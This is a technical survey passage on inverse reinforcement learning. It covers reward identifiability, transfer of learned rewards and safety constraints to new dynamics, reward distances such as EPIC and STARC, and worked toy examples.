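Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, describe all the rewards that fit such an expert. A reward r is consistent if and only if

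r = (E − γP)v − z,

where v is any function of the state, z is nowhere negative, and z is zero for every action the expert takes. The characterization for convex regularizers gives the same formula when the regularizer is zero. Here v is the expert's value function under r, and z(s,a) is the disadvantage of action a, the value lost by taking a once and then returning to the expert's policy. For a driver who always presses in the light car, the formula gives

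| State and action | Consistent rewards | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| slow, ease | 0.1 v(slow) − z(slow) | 0 |
| slow, press | v(slow) − 0.9 v(fast) | 0 |
| fast, ease | v(fast) − 0.9 v(slow) − z(fast) | 1 |
| fast, press | 0.1 v(fast) | 1 |

The true reward has v(slow) = 9, v(fast) = 10 and a disadvantage of 0.9 for easing in both states. The observer knows only that the two disadvantages are not negative. The rewards consistent with this fill a four-dimensional region, whereas those that fit the regularized driver form a plane. The region includes the zero reward, and multiplying a consistent reward by any positive number keeps it consistent, so the observer can't determine the reward's scale.

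A second expert also helps less without regularization. The light and heavy cars pass the rank test, so two regularized drivers identify the reward up to a constant. If both drivers are maximizers, both always press, and their behavior fits any reward equal to the true one plus light-car shaping with w below 10. The reward with w = −1, for example, gives 0.9 for pressing and nothing for easing. With swapped pedals, a maximizer of this reward who starts slow stays slow forever and loses all 9 available units of true reward.

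Ties between actions cause a further problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, shows that demonstrations determine the set of optimal policies in the source only if the expert uses every optimal action. An expert who always picks the same one of two equally good actions behaves just like an expert for whom the other action is worse. Skalse and Abate also prove that when inference assumes an optimal expert, the learned reward is guaranteed to have the right optimal policies only if that assumption holds exactly.

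### When the size of a disadvantage matters

Suppose the driver of the light car must now pay a known toll of 0.5 for each press. The transition law stays the same, so the source and target have the same shaping subspace. Two rewards that both fit the toll-free driver still disagree about what to do:

| Reward for each fast step | Disadvantage of easing without the toll | Best action with the toll |
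|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 0.9 | press |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | ease |

An agent with the smaller reward loses 4 units of value by easing. With a regularized expert, the action probabilities rule out this disagreement.

Without an added payoff, a common shaping subspace gives maximizers more protection. In the target, (E − γP)v is then still a shaping term, so it does not affect the ranking of policies. The remaining term, −z, is zero under the expert's policy and never positive, so the expert's policy is optimal for every consistent reward. It is the only optimal policy if all unused actions have positive disadvantages. The zero reward still makes every policy optimal. If the target agent is regularized, the size of the disadvantage matters again. With λ = 1, the rewards in the table make such an agent press 71 and 61 percent of the time in the toll-free light car.

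Even if the reward depends only on state, an unregularized expert's demonstrations may not determine it well enough to give optimal behavior under new dynamics. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C. An agent that has learned the order A, C, B still goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. An entropy-regularized expert would have shown the order of B and C by choosing B more often.

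### The assumption of Metelli and colleagues

Metelli and colleagues study an observer who samples transitions and expert actions in a source environment and already knows the target's transition law P' and discount factor γ'. They see that a consistent reward may fail in the target, and rule this out by assumption. Let 𝓡 be the set of rewards consistent with the expert in the source. Let 𝓡' be the set of rewards consistent in the target with the policy the expert would follow there under the true reward. Their Assumption 4.1 is

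𝓡 ⊆ 𝓡'.

They consider it unavoidable in this setting, because the observer cannot judge how bad the unused actions are. As alternatives, they mention watching the expert in several environments or assuming an expert whose action probabilities depend on the Q-values.

A short derivation, not in the paper, shows how strong the assumption is. If u is a shaping term in the source, both u and −u are consistent there. Under the assumption, the same target policy must be optimal for both, so it earns the highest and the lowest possible return under u. All policies therefore earn the same return under u, so u is a shaping term in the target too. The assumption thus requires the two shaping subspaces to coincide, and for unrestricted state-action rewards it can hold only where copying the expert would also work.

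The paper's error bounds address a different problem, that of estimating the expert's policy and the source law from samples. Let P̂ be the estimated law, and take any consistent reward with its v and z. Keeping the same v, replacing P by P̂, and setting z to zero wherever the observer thinks the expert acts gives a reward r̂ that fits the estimates. Metelli and colleagues obtain

|r(s,a) − r̂(s,a)| ≤ z(s,a) · 1[a wrongly attributed to the expert in s] + γ |Σ (P(s'|s,a) − P̂(s'|s,a)) v(s')|.

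The indicator 1[…] is 1 if the observer has made that mistake and 0 otherwise. If the expert always takes the same action in a state, observing the expert there once removes this part of the error and leaves only the error in the transition law.

Two further lemmas carry the error into the target. Let Q* and Q̂* be the optimal state-action values there for r and r̂, and let ‖·‖ be the largest absolute entry. Then

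‖Q* − Q̂*‖ ≤ ‖r − r̂‖ / (1 − γ') and regret ≤ 2‖Q* − Q̂*‖ / (1 − γ').

For γ' = 0.9, this limits the regret to 200 times the largest reward error. Comparing returns directly gives a factor of only 20, because replacing r with r̂ changes any policy's return by at most ‖r − r̂‖/(1 − γ'), and the comparison applies this bound twice.

With equal numbers of samples from every state-action pair, the values in the target are accurate to within ε after a number of samples of order

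γ² R² |S||A| / ((1 − γ')² (1 − γ)² ε²),

up to logarithmic factors, where R limits the size of the rewards. For the two-state driving task with both discount factors at 0.9, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, this expression is about 3 million. Metelli and colleagues also propose an algorithm, TRAVEL, that takes more samples where errors could affect the target values most. On a chain of six states, it came close to the best policy with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed.

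These guarantees concern the whole set of consistent rewards. For every reward in the exact set, the estimated set contains one with similar optimal values in the target, and vice versa. But the observer has to pick a single reward. The guarantee compares that reward with a nearby consistent reward, which need not be the true one, so even the zero reward satisfies it with no error. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) raises the related practical objection that the consistent set is infinite and no algorithm can output all of it, and proposes grading rewards by how well they fit instead of classifying them as right or wrong. Lazzati and Metelli choose a robust policy or an average reward from a bounded consistent set.

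The method of choosing a reward also mattered in the experiments. Metelli and colleagues used a 3 × 3 grid with an obstacle in the middle, which pushed the agent back with probability 0.8 in the source and with probability 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 in the targets. Copying the expert worked less well as the target differed more from the source, while the learned reward led to an optimal policy. The theory does not explain this success, because Assumption 4.1 does not hold for unrestricted rewards where copying fails. A more likely explanation is that the rewards depended only on the state and that the algorithm chose the reward with the largest gap between the expert's actions and the others. On 200 random environments, picking a consistent reward at random gave much slower progress than three standard selection rules.

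### Learning from many tasks

The observer can also use the toll to measure the reward for a fast step. If the observer raises the toll gradually, the driver of the light car stops pressing when it exceeds 0.9 times that reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) builds on this idea. A person has a fixed, unknown reward θ(s) for each state, with values between −1 and 1. In each task, the person maximizes θ plus a known task reward R. The tasks may also differ in their transition laws and starting distributions. Two rewards θ lead to the same optimal policies in all such tasks if and only if they differ by a constant. The scale of θ is no longer arbitrary, because the task rewards have known sizes.

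If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find θ to within ε in every state after a number of demonstrations of order log(1/ε). The proof uses an environment where, from each state, the person can either stay forever or move permanently to a reference state with zero total reward. If the person stays in state s, then θ(s) + R(s) ≥ 0, and if the person leaves, then θ(s) + R(s) ≤ 0. By changing R(s), the learner halves the interval of possible values each time. Because the person starts in a random state other than the reference state, one demonstration, given as a full record of how often the person visits each state, covers all states at once. An accuracy of 0.01 takes seven demonstrations, however many states there are. Amin and colleagues mention that a similar proof works if the learner can change only the environment and not the task rewards. The learner then cannot find the scale of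 θ, but the scale does not affect how an ordinary maximizer behaves.

A learner who cannot choose the tasks can still limit its mistakes, even if an adversary picks every task. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy loses more than ε per step. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true θ and plans each task with its center c. Let x be the state frequencies of the learner's policy and x* those of the demonstration. After a mistake,

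(R + θ)·(x* − x) > ε and (R + c)·(x* − x) ≤ 0,

so (θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε. The true reward must therefore lie in one particular half of the ellipsoid. The learner encloses that half in a new ellipsoid, whose volume is smaller by a factor of at least exp(1/(2(d + 1))), where d is the number of unknown reward values. Since the cuts never remove rewards within ε/2 of the true one, the volume cannot shrink forever. The total number of mistakes is at most

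2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε).

With ε = 0.01, this upper bound is 23 mistakes for two states and about 19,600 for a grid of 36 cells. Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force any learner to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. If the person demonstrates single trajectories instead of complete state frequencies, the upper bound grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

The learner can satisfy the mistake bound without identifying θ. If the adversary repeats one task forever, the learner can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, while learning nothing more about the reward. The bound limits how often transfer fails over a sequence of tasks, but the learner can't use it to determine whether the next task will be one of the failures, so the person has to check every proposed policy.

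### Distances that bound regret

A designer who knows the true reward, as in a benchmark, can compare it with a learned reward directly. The ordinary distance between two reward vectors is a poor guide, because large shaping terms may be harmless and two tiny rewards with opposite signs lead to opposite behavior. Gleave and colleagues therefore propose the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It applies to rewards r(s,a,s') that may depend on the next state, and replaces each by

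C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + E[γ r(s',A,S') − r(s,A,S') − γ r(S,A,S')],

where S, S' and A are drawn independently from fixed distributions. This cancels any shaping term of the form v(s) − γv(s'). If ρ is the correlation between the two resulting rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, the EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores positive rescaling.

None of these steps uses the transition law, so the resulting regret bound covers changed dynamics. For two optimal policies without regularization, Gleave and colleagues prove that

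regret ≤ 16 K ‖r‖ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖r‖ is the L2 norm of the true reward, and K measures coverage. At any time step, neither policy may make a transition more than K times as likely as it is under the chosen distribution. With a uniform distribution, K is at most |S|²|A|. In the light car, K is 8. Taking ‖r‖ as a root mean square, the bound is then about 905D, so D must be below 0.01 before the bound rules out even the largest possible loss of 9.

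Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that use the transition law P. A STARC distance first removes all shaping under P and all shifts of reward among next states that preserve the average. It then divides each reward by its size and measures how far apart the results are. Apart from the rescaling, this resembles the distance d_P used in the bounds from principal angles. Let J(π) be the return of policy π under the true reward. If the learned reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

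J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d,

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for that environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for the worst pair of policies. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, measured as a share of what is at stake in that environment. EPIC gives neither bound on this relative loss.

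The table compares newly calculated EPIC and STARC distances. The EPIC calculations use uniform distributions. The STARC calculations average over next states, remove the shaping by perpendicular projection, scale the rewards to length 1 and take half the distance between them. In the last row, both the true and the learned reward include a bonus of 200 for each rainy step, and the driver cannot influence the rain.

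| Learned reward | Environment | EPIC | STARC | Maximizer's loss, starting slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true reward plus shaping with w = 20 | light car | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| the same | heavy car | 0.37 | 1 | 8.18 |
| −1 instead of 1 for each fast step | light car in the rain | 0.005 | 1 | 9 |

The STARC distance can therefore be zero in the source and as large as possible in the target, so certifying transfer with STARC requires computing it under the target's transition law. The EPIC distance is the same in both cars. In the rain, however, the shared rain bonus dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is tiny even though the driver loses as much reward as possible. The theorem still holds because the bonus also makes ‖r‖ large, which raises the upper bound on regret to about 900.

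No distance between rewards can, in every environment, be small exactly when regret is small. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, regret is always zero, however different the rewards are.

### What changed dynamics allow in the worst case

Skalse and Abate use a STARC distance to measure how much consistent rewards can disagree in a new environment, allowing rewards that depend on the next state. Their theorem covers every kind of expert whose behavior depends only on the average reward over next states, including maximizers and entropy-regularized experts. If the target's transition law differs at all from the source's, the largest distance in the target between two consistent rewards is 1, whatever policy the expert follows. Some pairs of consistent rewards then rank the target's policies in opposite, or almost opposite, order.

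Their example is a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. A move to the right takes the agent directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other moves work in the same way. The numbers below are one choice that fits their description:

| Step the agent actually makes | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| directly right | 1 | −1 |
| diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
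| directly left | −1 | 1 |
| diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| directly up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, both rewards average 1 for the command to go right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down, so each expert behaves the same under either reward. If the grid stops being slippery, Reward 1 favors going right and Reward 2 favors going left.

The theorem relies on this freedom to shift reward among next states, so it does not apply to rewards that depend only on the state and action, as the loaded van example showed. It also describes the most extreme pairs in an unbounded set, so it does not show that a typical consistent reward fails when the dynamics change slightly.

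When the discount factor changes, ordinary shaping is enough to produce the same maximal disagreement, as long as the agent's actions affect the next state in at least one state. Suppose an agent can go to a goal directly or through an intermediate state, and we add 90 to the reward for entering the intermediate state and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it. At γ = 0.9, this doesn't change the return of the detour, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. At γ = 0.8, it raises the return of the detour by 90 − 0.8 × 100 = 10.

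## Transferring safety constraints

Agents often have to respect a limit while collecting reward. In a constrained decision process, a cost c(s,a) measures harm or risk, and its expected discounted total must stay below a threshold. An expert who obeys this limit may avoid behavior that would earn more reward, so the demonstrations reflect both the reward and the limit. The observer may know either one and want to learn the other.

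### Known limits and an unknown reward

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate the first case by adding a limit to their example with one state, two actions and the true reward [0, 2]. The entropy-regularized expert (λ = 1) would take the second action 88 percent of the time, but a rule caps it at 75 percent, so the expert takes it exactly that often. An observer who overlooks the cap infers that the gap between the two rewards is log 3, about 1.10, instead of the true gap of 2. If the observer knows about the cap, they can conclude only that the gap is at least 1.10, since any larger gap would produce the same behavior.

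With several states and limits, the same thing happens for each active limit, meaning one that the expert meets with equality. Let cᵢ be the cost for limit i. For a steep regularizer f, the consistent rewards are

r = ∇f(μ) + u + Σ ξᵢcᵢ, with u in U_P and every ξᵢ ≥ 0, summed over active limits.

The last term is a cone because it contains all nonnegative combinations of the active costs. Adding a positive multiple of an active cost to the reward rewards more of the costly behavior, but the limit doesn't allow more, so the expert's behavior stays the same. Even an entropy-regularized expert therefore no longer identifies the reward up to shaping.

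In the one-state example, whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the cap changes. If the target has a cap of 50 percent, every consistent reward gives a policy that takes the second action half the time. If the target has no cap, the policy takes that action 75 percent of the time when the reward gap is 1.10, and almost 100 percent of the time when the gap is 100. The constrained version of the theorem on transfer to all nearby transition laws also requires transfer to every threshold. Such transfer is again possible only if the reward is identified up to a constant.

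### Replacing a limit with a penalty

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, if the regularizer is strictly convex and some policy satisfies all limits with room to spare, the constrained expert behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent with the reward r − Σ ξᵢcᵢ, for some multipliers ξᵢ ≥ 0. In the example, the multiplier is 2 − 1.10 = 0.90, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning recovers the penalized gap of 1.10. The multiplier depends on the reward, the threshold and the transition law, so treating the limit as part of the reward is right only for the source.

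In their experiment on a grid of 36 cells, when they ignored the limits during learning and used a feature for every cell, the learned reward could absorb the penalties. Its occupancy measure differed from the optimal one by a total of 0.009 with the limits in place and 0.28 without them. When they used features for the boundary cells only, the reward could not represent the penalties, and the difference was 0.095 with the limits and 0.24 without them.

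A change in the dynamics causes the same problem. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action and a risky one whose reward is 2 higher. The risky action causes harm with probability 0.2, and the average number of harms per step must not exceed 0.1. With λ = 1 and no limit, the agent would take the risky action 88 percent of the time and cause 0.176 harms per step. A penalty of 2 on the risky action cancels its advantage, so the agent takes it half the time and just meets the limit. A penalty of 10 for each harm has the same effect, since 0.2 × 10 = 2.

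| Environment | Penalty of 2 on the risky action | Penalty of 10 per harm | Limit of 0.1 on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50%, harm 0.10 | 50%, harm 0.10 | 50%, harm 0.10 |
| Harm has probability 0.4 | 50%, harm 0.20 | 12%, harm 0.05 | 25%, harm 0.10 |
| Harm has probability 0.1 | 50%, harm 0.05 | 73%, harm 0.07 | 88%, harm 0.09 |
| Advantage of the risky action is 4 | 88%, harm 0.18 | 88%, harm 0.18 | 50%, harm 0.10 |

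When harm becomes twice as likely, an agent penalized for the action behaves as it did before, so the harm doubles. An agent penalized per harm becomes more cautious than the limit requires. Either agent would need a new multiplier to meet the limit exactly, with a penalty of 3.10 on the action or about 7.7 per harm.

The limit itself transfers only if the cost counts actual harms and the agent knows their new probability. If the observer had recorded a cost of 0.2 for the risky action, the agent would conclude that it is still allowed to take that action half the time. It would then cause 0.2 harms per step.

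For an ordinary maximizer, no penalty can replace the limit, even in the source environment. The best policy within the limit takes the risky action half the time. A maximizer always takes it if the penalty is just below 2 and never takes it if the penalty is just above 2. At exactly 2 the agent is indifferent, so the penalty doesn't keep it within the limit.

### Inferring a constraint when the reward is known

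In the second case, the observer knows the reward and wants to find out what the expert avoids. Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry proposed a method for small, finite environments that adds forbidden state-action pairs one at a time. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to continuous environments with a neural network that estimates whether each state-action pair is allowed. Training lowers the network's output for pairs that the expert does not visit but an agent maximizing the known reward does. An additional term in the training objective keeps the forbidden set small.

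Such methods have to learn a cost, a multiplier and a policy together. In 2024, Adriana Hugessen and colleagues proposed combining the cost and its multiplier into a single correction to the reward, and found that this worked at least as well. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two approaches for a known reward r and an expert without regularization:

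- Inverse constrained reinforcement learning looks for a cost c such that the expert is optimal among all policies that keep the discounted total of c within the threshold.
- Inverse reward correction looks for a term Δr such that the expert is optimal for r + Δr without any limit.

A threshold of zero makes the constraint hard, so the agent may never incur any cost. A positive threshold makes it soft.

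The possible corrections are the rewards consistent with an unregularized expert, minus r. They include Δr = −r, which cancels the whole reward and makes every policy optimal. A learned cost has to meet stricter conditions, which use the reward advantage of an action, the extra reward from taking it once and then following the expert. Yue and colleagues give three:

1. Actions that the expert takes have the same expected total cost as the expert's policy.
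2. Unused actions with a positive reward advantage have a higher expected total cost.
3. All other unused actions have no higher expected total cost.

The second condition rules out the trivial answer, because if the expert avoids an action that would earn more reward, the constraint must be the reason. The third condition is a convention that keeps the constraint small, since the expert would still be optimal if an unattractive action were also forbidden. The analysis covers hard constraints, and soft constraints with a deterministic expert, so it excludes an expert who randomizes to stay within a limit.

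Learning a correction takes fewer samples according to the available bounds. Let R and C be the largest reward and cost, and let a be the smallest nonzero size of a reward advantage. To estimate the whole set of solutions to within ε by sampling every state-action pair equally often, it is enough to take samples of order

correction: 4γ²R²|S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

cost: γ²σ²|S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²), where σ = √3 γC [R(3 + γ)/a + 1 − γ],

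up to logarithmic factors. For two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, R = C = 1, a = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, these expressions are about 13 million and 15 billion. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward advantages, which the observer must estimate to decide which actions the cost has to forbid. But both are upper bounds, so they do not prove that learning a cost needs more data.

### How corrected rewards fail

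A correction only has to be large enough to deter the expert from the options it passed up in the source environment. Yue and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a grid with two columns and five rows. The agent starts at the bottom left and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the top left, with a discount factor of γ = 0.7. The middle cell of the left column is off limits, so the expert goes around it through the right column.

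A correction of −3 for entering the forbidden cell explains this behavior. From the cell just below, going up is worth −3 + 0.7 × 7 = 1.9, and going right is worth 2.4. In the target, the goal is worth 20 and movement in four cells is sometimes random. Going up is then worth 6.8 and going right 4.0, so the agent enters the forbidden cell.

The target changes both the reward and the dynamics, but either kind of change alone can make going up better than going right. With the higher reward and no randomness, going right is worth 4.8, compared with 6.8 for going up. With the original reward and a one-in-four chance that a move from the right column leaves the agent in place, going right is worth 1.8, just below the 1.9 for going up. The source expert's behavior is consistent with any correction of −2.5 or lower, but no fixed correction is large enough for every target. A hard constraint on the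 cell works for every target because no reward can outweigh it.

Yue and colleagues' general condition for such failures is that the forbidden action's value rises enough after the transfer to exceed the values of the alternatives. They split each change in value into parts due to the new reward, the new transition law and the new policy. For a learned cost, the part due to the new reward disappears. This advantage remains with soft constraints, but the cost can then fail when the dynamics change.

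Their example of that failure uses the same grid. Entering the middle cell now has a true cost of 1, and the threshold is 0.8 × 0.7² = 0.392. (The threshold as printed has an exponent of −2, but discounting requires 2.) The straight path enters the cell at the third step, so its discounted cost is 0.49, which exceeds the threshold. An observer may infer a cost of 0.85, since 0.85 × 0.49 ≈ 0.417 also rules out the path. In the target, going up leads into the cell only 90 percent of the time. The true discounted cost of the straight path is then 0.441, still above the threshold, but the learned cost gives 0.375, so the agent takes the path. The demonstrations show only that the cost is more than 0.8, which is not enough to rule out the path in the target.

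The main experiments used four grids of 49 cells. The share of random moves rose from 5 percent in the source to 10 percent in the target, and the reward at the goal rose from 1 in the source to 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four targets. Corrected rewards fitted the source expert sooner but led to unsafe policies in all four targets, while the learned costs produced safe policies with nearly the expert's return. In another test, with a soft constraint, only the goal reward changed. The corrected reward was safe up to a goal reward of 1.4 and unsafe from 1.6, while the learned cost was safe at every value tested, up to 2.

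These results are strong evidence about changed rewards but weak evidence about changed dynamics, because the four grids changed both at once and changed the reward much more. A test with a simulated running robot raised the rewards by 10 percent and added noise to the robot's observations, which doesn't change its dynamics. Corrected rewards failed there too, and learned costs transferred better.

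A compromise is to learn the constraint as part of the reward but recompute its weight in each new environment. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, do this without knowing the task reward. They first learn a total reward from the demonstrations. They then search a chosen class of task rewards for the one whose policy is closest to the expert's, and treat the rest of the total reward as a negative cost. The target agent receives a new task reward and a cost limit equal to the highest cost in the demonstrations, and recomputes the multiplier that weights the cost.

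One of their tasks was to carry an object on a tray without tilting it by more than 15 degrees. The researchers trained on 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and tested on three types of object, so the dynamics changed too. Across their simulated tasks, they report success rates in new scenarios up to 72 percent higher than the next best method's. Recomputing the weight works for the last row of the risky-action table, where only the reward changes. But if the learned cost is attached to the action, recomputing the weight does not help when harm becomes more likely, because the agent still takes the action half the time.

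### Limits that never bind in the source

An observer can learn about a limit only if it changes what the expert does. Suppose the source is the version of the risky task where harm has probability 0.1. The expert takes the risky action 88 percent of the time and causes 0.088 harms per step, which is within the limit. The expert would behave the same way with a limit of 0.1, 0.5 or none. If the observer assumes no limit and applies what it learned where harm has probability 0.4, the agent causes 0.35 harms per step.

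When a limit is known but the expert does not reach it, its multiplier is zero, so it adds nothing to the set of consistent rewards. When the limit is unknown, more demonstrations of the same task can show only that it is at least as high as the harm the expert already causes.

Demonstrations can also fail to reveal hard constraints. An unregularized expert avoids a forbidden action that earns less reward anyway, and the third condition of Yue and colleagues then does not penalize that action. If a change in the reward or the dynamics makes the action attractive, the agent will take it. Their safety guarantee therefore covers only state-action pairs that would earn extra reward and violate the constraint in both environments. They assume that at least one such pair exists, but nothing stops the agent from taking a forbidden action that becomes attractive only in the target environment.

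An entropy-regularized expert reveals more about hard constraints because it occasionally takes even bad actions if they are allowed. With λ = 1, it chooses an allowed action whose Q-value is 5 lower than the only alternative 0.7 percent of the time. The chance of not seeing that action in 1,000 visits to the state is about 0.1 percent, so its absence would be good evidence of a ban. If the difference is 10, the chance of not seeing an allowed action is 96 percent, so its absence is hardly evidence of a ban. Demonstrations of several tasks with different rewards help because different actions can be attractive in different tasks.

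### A bound on the loss from a transferred cost

An agent can easily avoid harm by doing only what the expert did, but it may then earn little reward. Yue and colleagues therefore take the regret bound for one expert and a nearby target and adapt it from rewards to costs. They again assume an entropy-regularized agent and a minimum visit frequency, though the minimum now applies only to allowed states. They also assume that the true cost c is the same in both environments.

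Let r' be the target's reward and λ' the correct multiplier for the true constraint there. They call a learned cost ĉ ε-transferable if the truly optimal target policy loses at most ε under the penalized reward r' − λ'ĉ. Suppose that this loss would be at most ε₁ with the same reward and multiplier under the source's transition law. Let d be the distance between c and ĉ, ignoring shaping terms of the target. Their argument then gives

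ε = (2/η) max{ (λ'd)² sin² θ_max, 2ε₁/σ },

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the two shaping subspaces, and η and σ are the constants from the reward bounds (this σ is unrelated to the one in the sample sizes). The theorem as printed leaves out λ' and halves the first term, but the proof supports only the version given here.

As with rewards, fitting the source well does not remove the angle term. An observer also cannot check the conditions directly, because both d and λ' depend on the true cost.

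The bound is also a poor guide to actual harm, because it keeps the correct multiplier λ' fixed, while an agent with the wrong cost would compute a different one. In the risky task with a harm probability of 0.4, λ' is about 7.7, and the true constraint allows the risky action only 25 percent of the time. If the learned cost of that action is still 0.2, an agent with this multiplier takes it 61 percent of the time, and an agent that applies the limit of 0.1 to the learned cost takes it 50 percent of the time. Also, an entropy-regularized agent gives every action some probability, so a finite multiplier cannot represent a hard constraint.

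### Learned constraints that absorb the dynamics

The advantage of constraints over penalties depends on learning the right constraint. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, argue that the usual methods learn something else. They distinguish two sets of states:

- the failure set, where the agent has already violated the constraint, for example by hitting a wall, and
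- the backward reachable tube, which also includes every state from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding failure, whatever it does.

Only the failure set is independent of the dynamics. Suppose a fast car needs one cell to stop and a fast truck needs three. The car's tube contains the wall and every state where the car is fast and at most one cell from the wall. The truck's tube extends to three cells.

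Qadri and colleagues first prove that avoiding the failure set and avoiding its tube lead to the same optimal policies. A policy that never fails can never enter the tube, because from there it could not guarantee staying out of the failure set. A policy that avoids the tube also avoids the failure set, because the tube contains it. Both constraints therefore allow the same policies, so it is impossible to determine from demonstrations in this system which constraint the demonstrator followed.

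Their second result explains why a standard method returns the tube. The method compares the states visited by the expert with those visited by an unconstrained agent. The best classifier for this comparison assigns each state the cost

ĉ(s) = log [ρ(s)/ρ_E(s)],

where ρ and ρ_E are the visit frequencies of the unconstrained agent and the expert. Entropy regularization makes the unconstrained agent visit every state. The expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it, so ĉ is infinite exactly on the tube. With finite data, the ratio is also infinite at safe states that the expert happened not to visit, so practical methods need a restricted class of functions or demonstrations of many tasks.

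The experiments simulated a car, described by its position and heading, that had to avoid a round obstacle of radius 1. One version could change its speed and direction by up to 1.5 units, and a less agile version by up to 0.7. For each version, the researchers collected about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals, and trained a neural network to infer the constraint. They computed the true tubes separately with a numerical solver. The less agile car had the larger tube. In both cases, the learned constraint resembled the tube, with some errors where the demonstrations were sparse.

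They discuss transfer by reasoning from these tubes, without testing it in an experiment:

| Constraint learned from | Used for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a system agile enough that its tube is just the failure set | a less agile system | correct |
| a less agile system | a more agile system | too cautious |
| a moderately agile system | a less agile system | too cautious |

In the last case, the agent treats the learned tube as the failure set and adds its own safety margin. In the second case, a car with the truck's constraint has to slow down four cells from the wall, although two would be enough. If the car starts inside the truck's tube, no policy satisfies the constraint.

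These errors are all on the side of caution. A tube always contains the failure set, so an agent that stays out of a correctly learned tube is safe under any dynamics. A constraint on actions does not give this protection. Suppose the light car starts slow and must never be fast. A driver who likes speed then always eases off, and the observer can explain this with a ban on either the fast state or pressing the pedal. Both bans satisfy the three conditions of Yue and colleagues. If the pedals are swapped, the ban on the fast state still keeps the car safe, but the ban on pressing forces it into the fast state.

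The argument also helps explain why Anwar and colleagues succeeded earlier. They taught a simulated four-legged robot to stay out of a region, then transferred the learned constraint to a simpler robot and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Both matched experts that knew the true constraint. Two other methods prevented all violations but were so restrictive that the robots earned less reward than agents that ignored the constraint. The true constraint depended only on position, and for the simpler robot the researchers gave the network only position coordinates, so it could not represent how braking distance varies with speed. According to Qadri and colleagues, agile systems like those in much of the earlier work also have tubes that barely extend beyond the failure set, so the distinction was easy to miss.

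As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint under each of several dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. The failure set lies in every tube, so it stays forbidden. How many other states become allowed depends on how the tubes overlap. With the car and the truck, the overlap is the car's tube, so the truck's demonstrations add nothing. For a boat near a rock, a north wind makes the water north of the rock dangerous, and a south wind makes the water south of it dangerous, so the two tubes may share little more than the rock.
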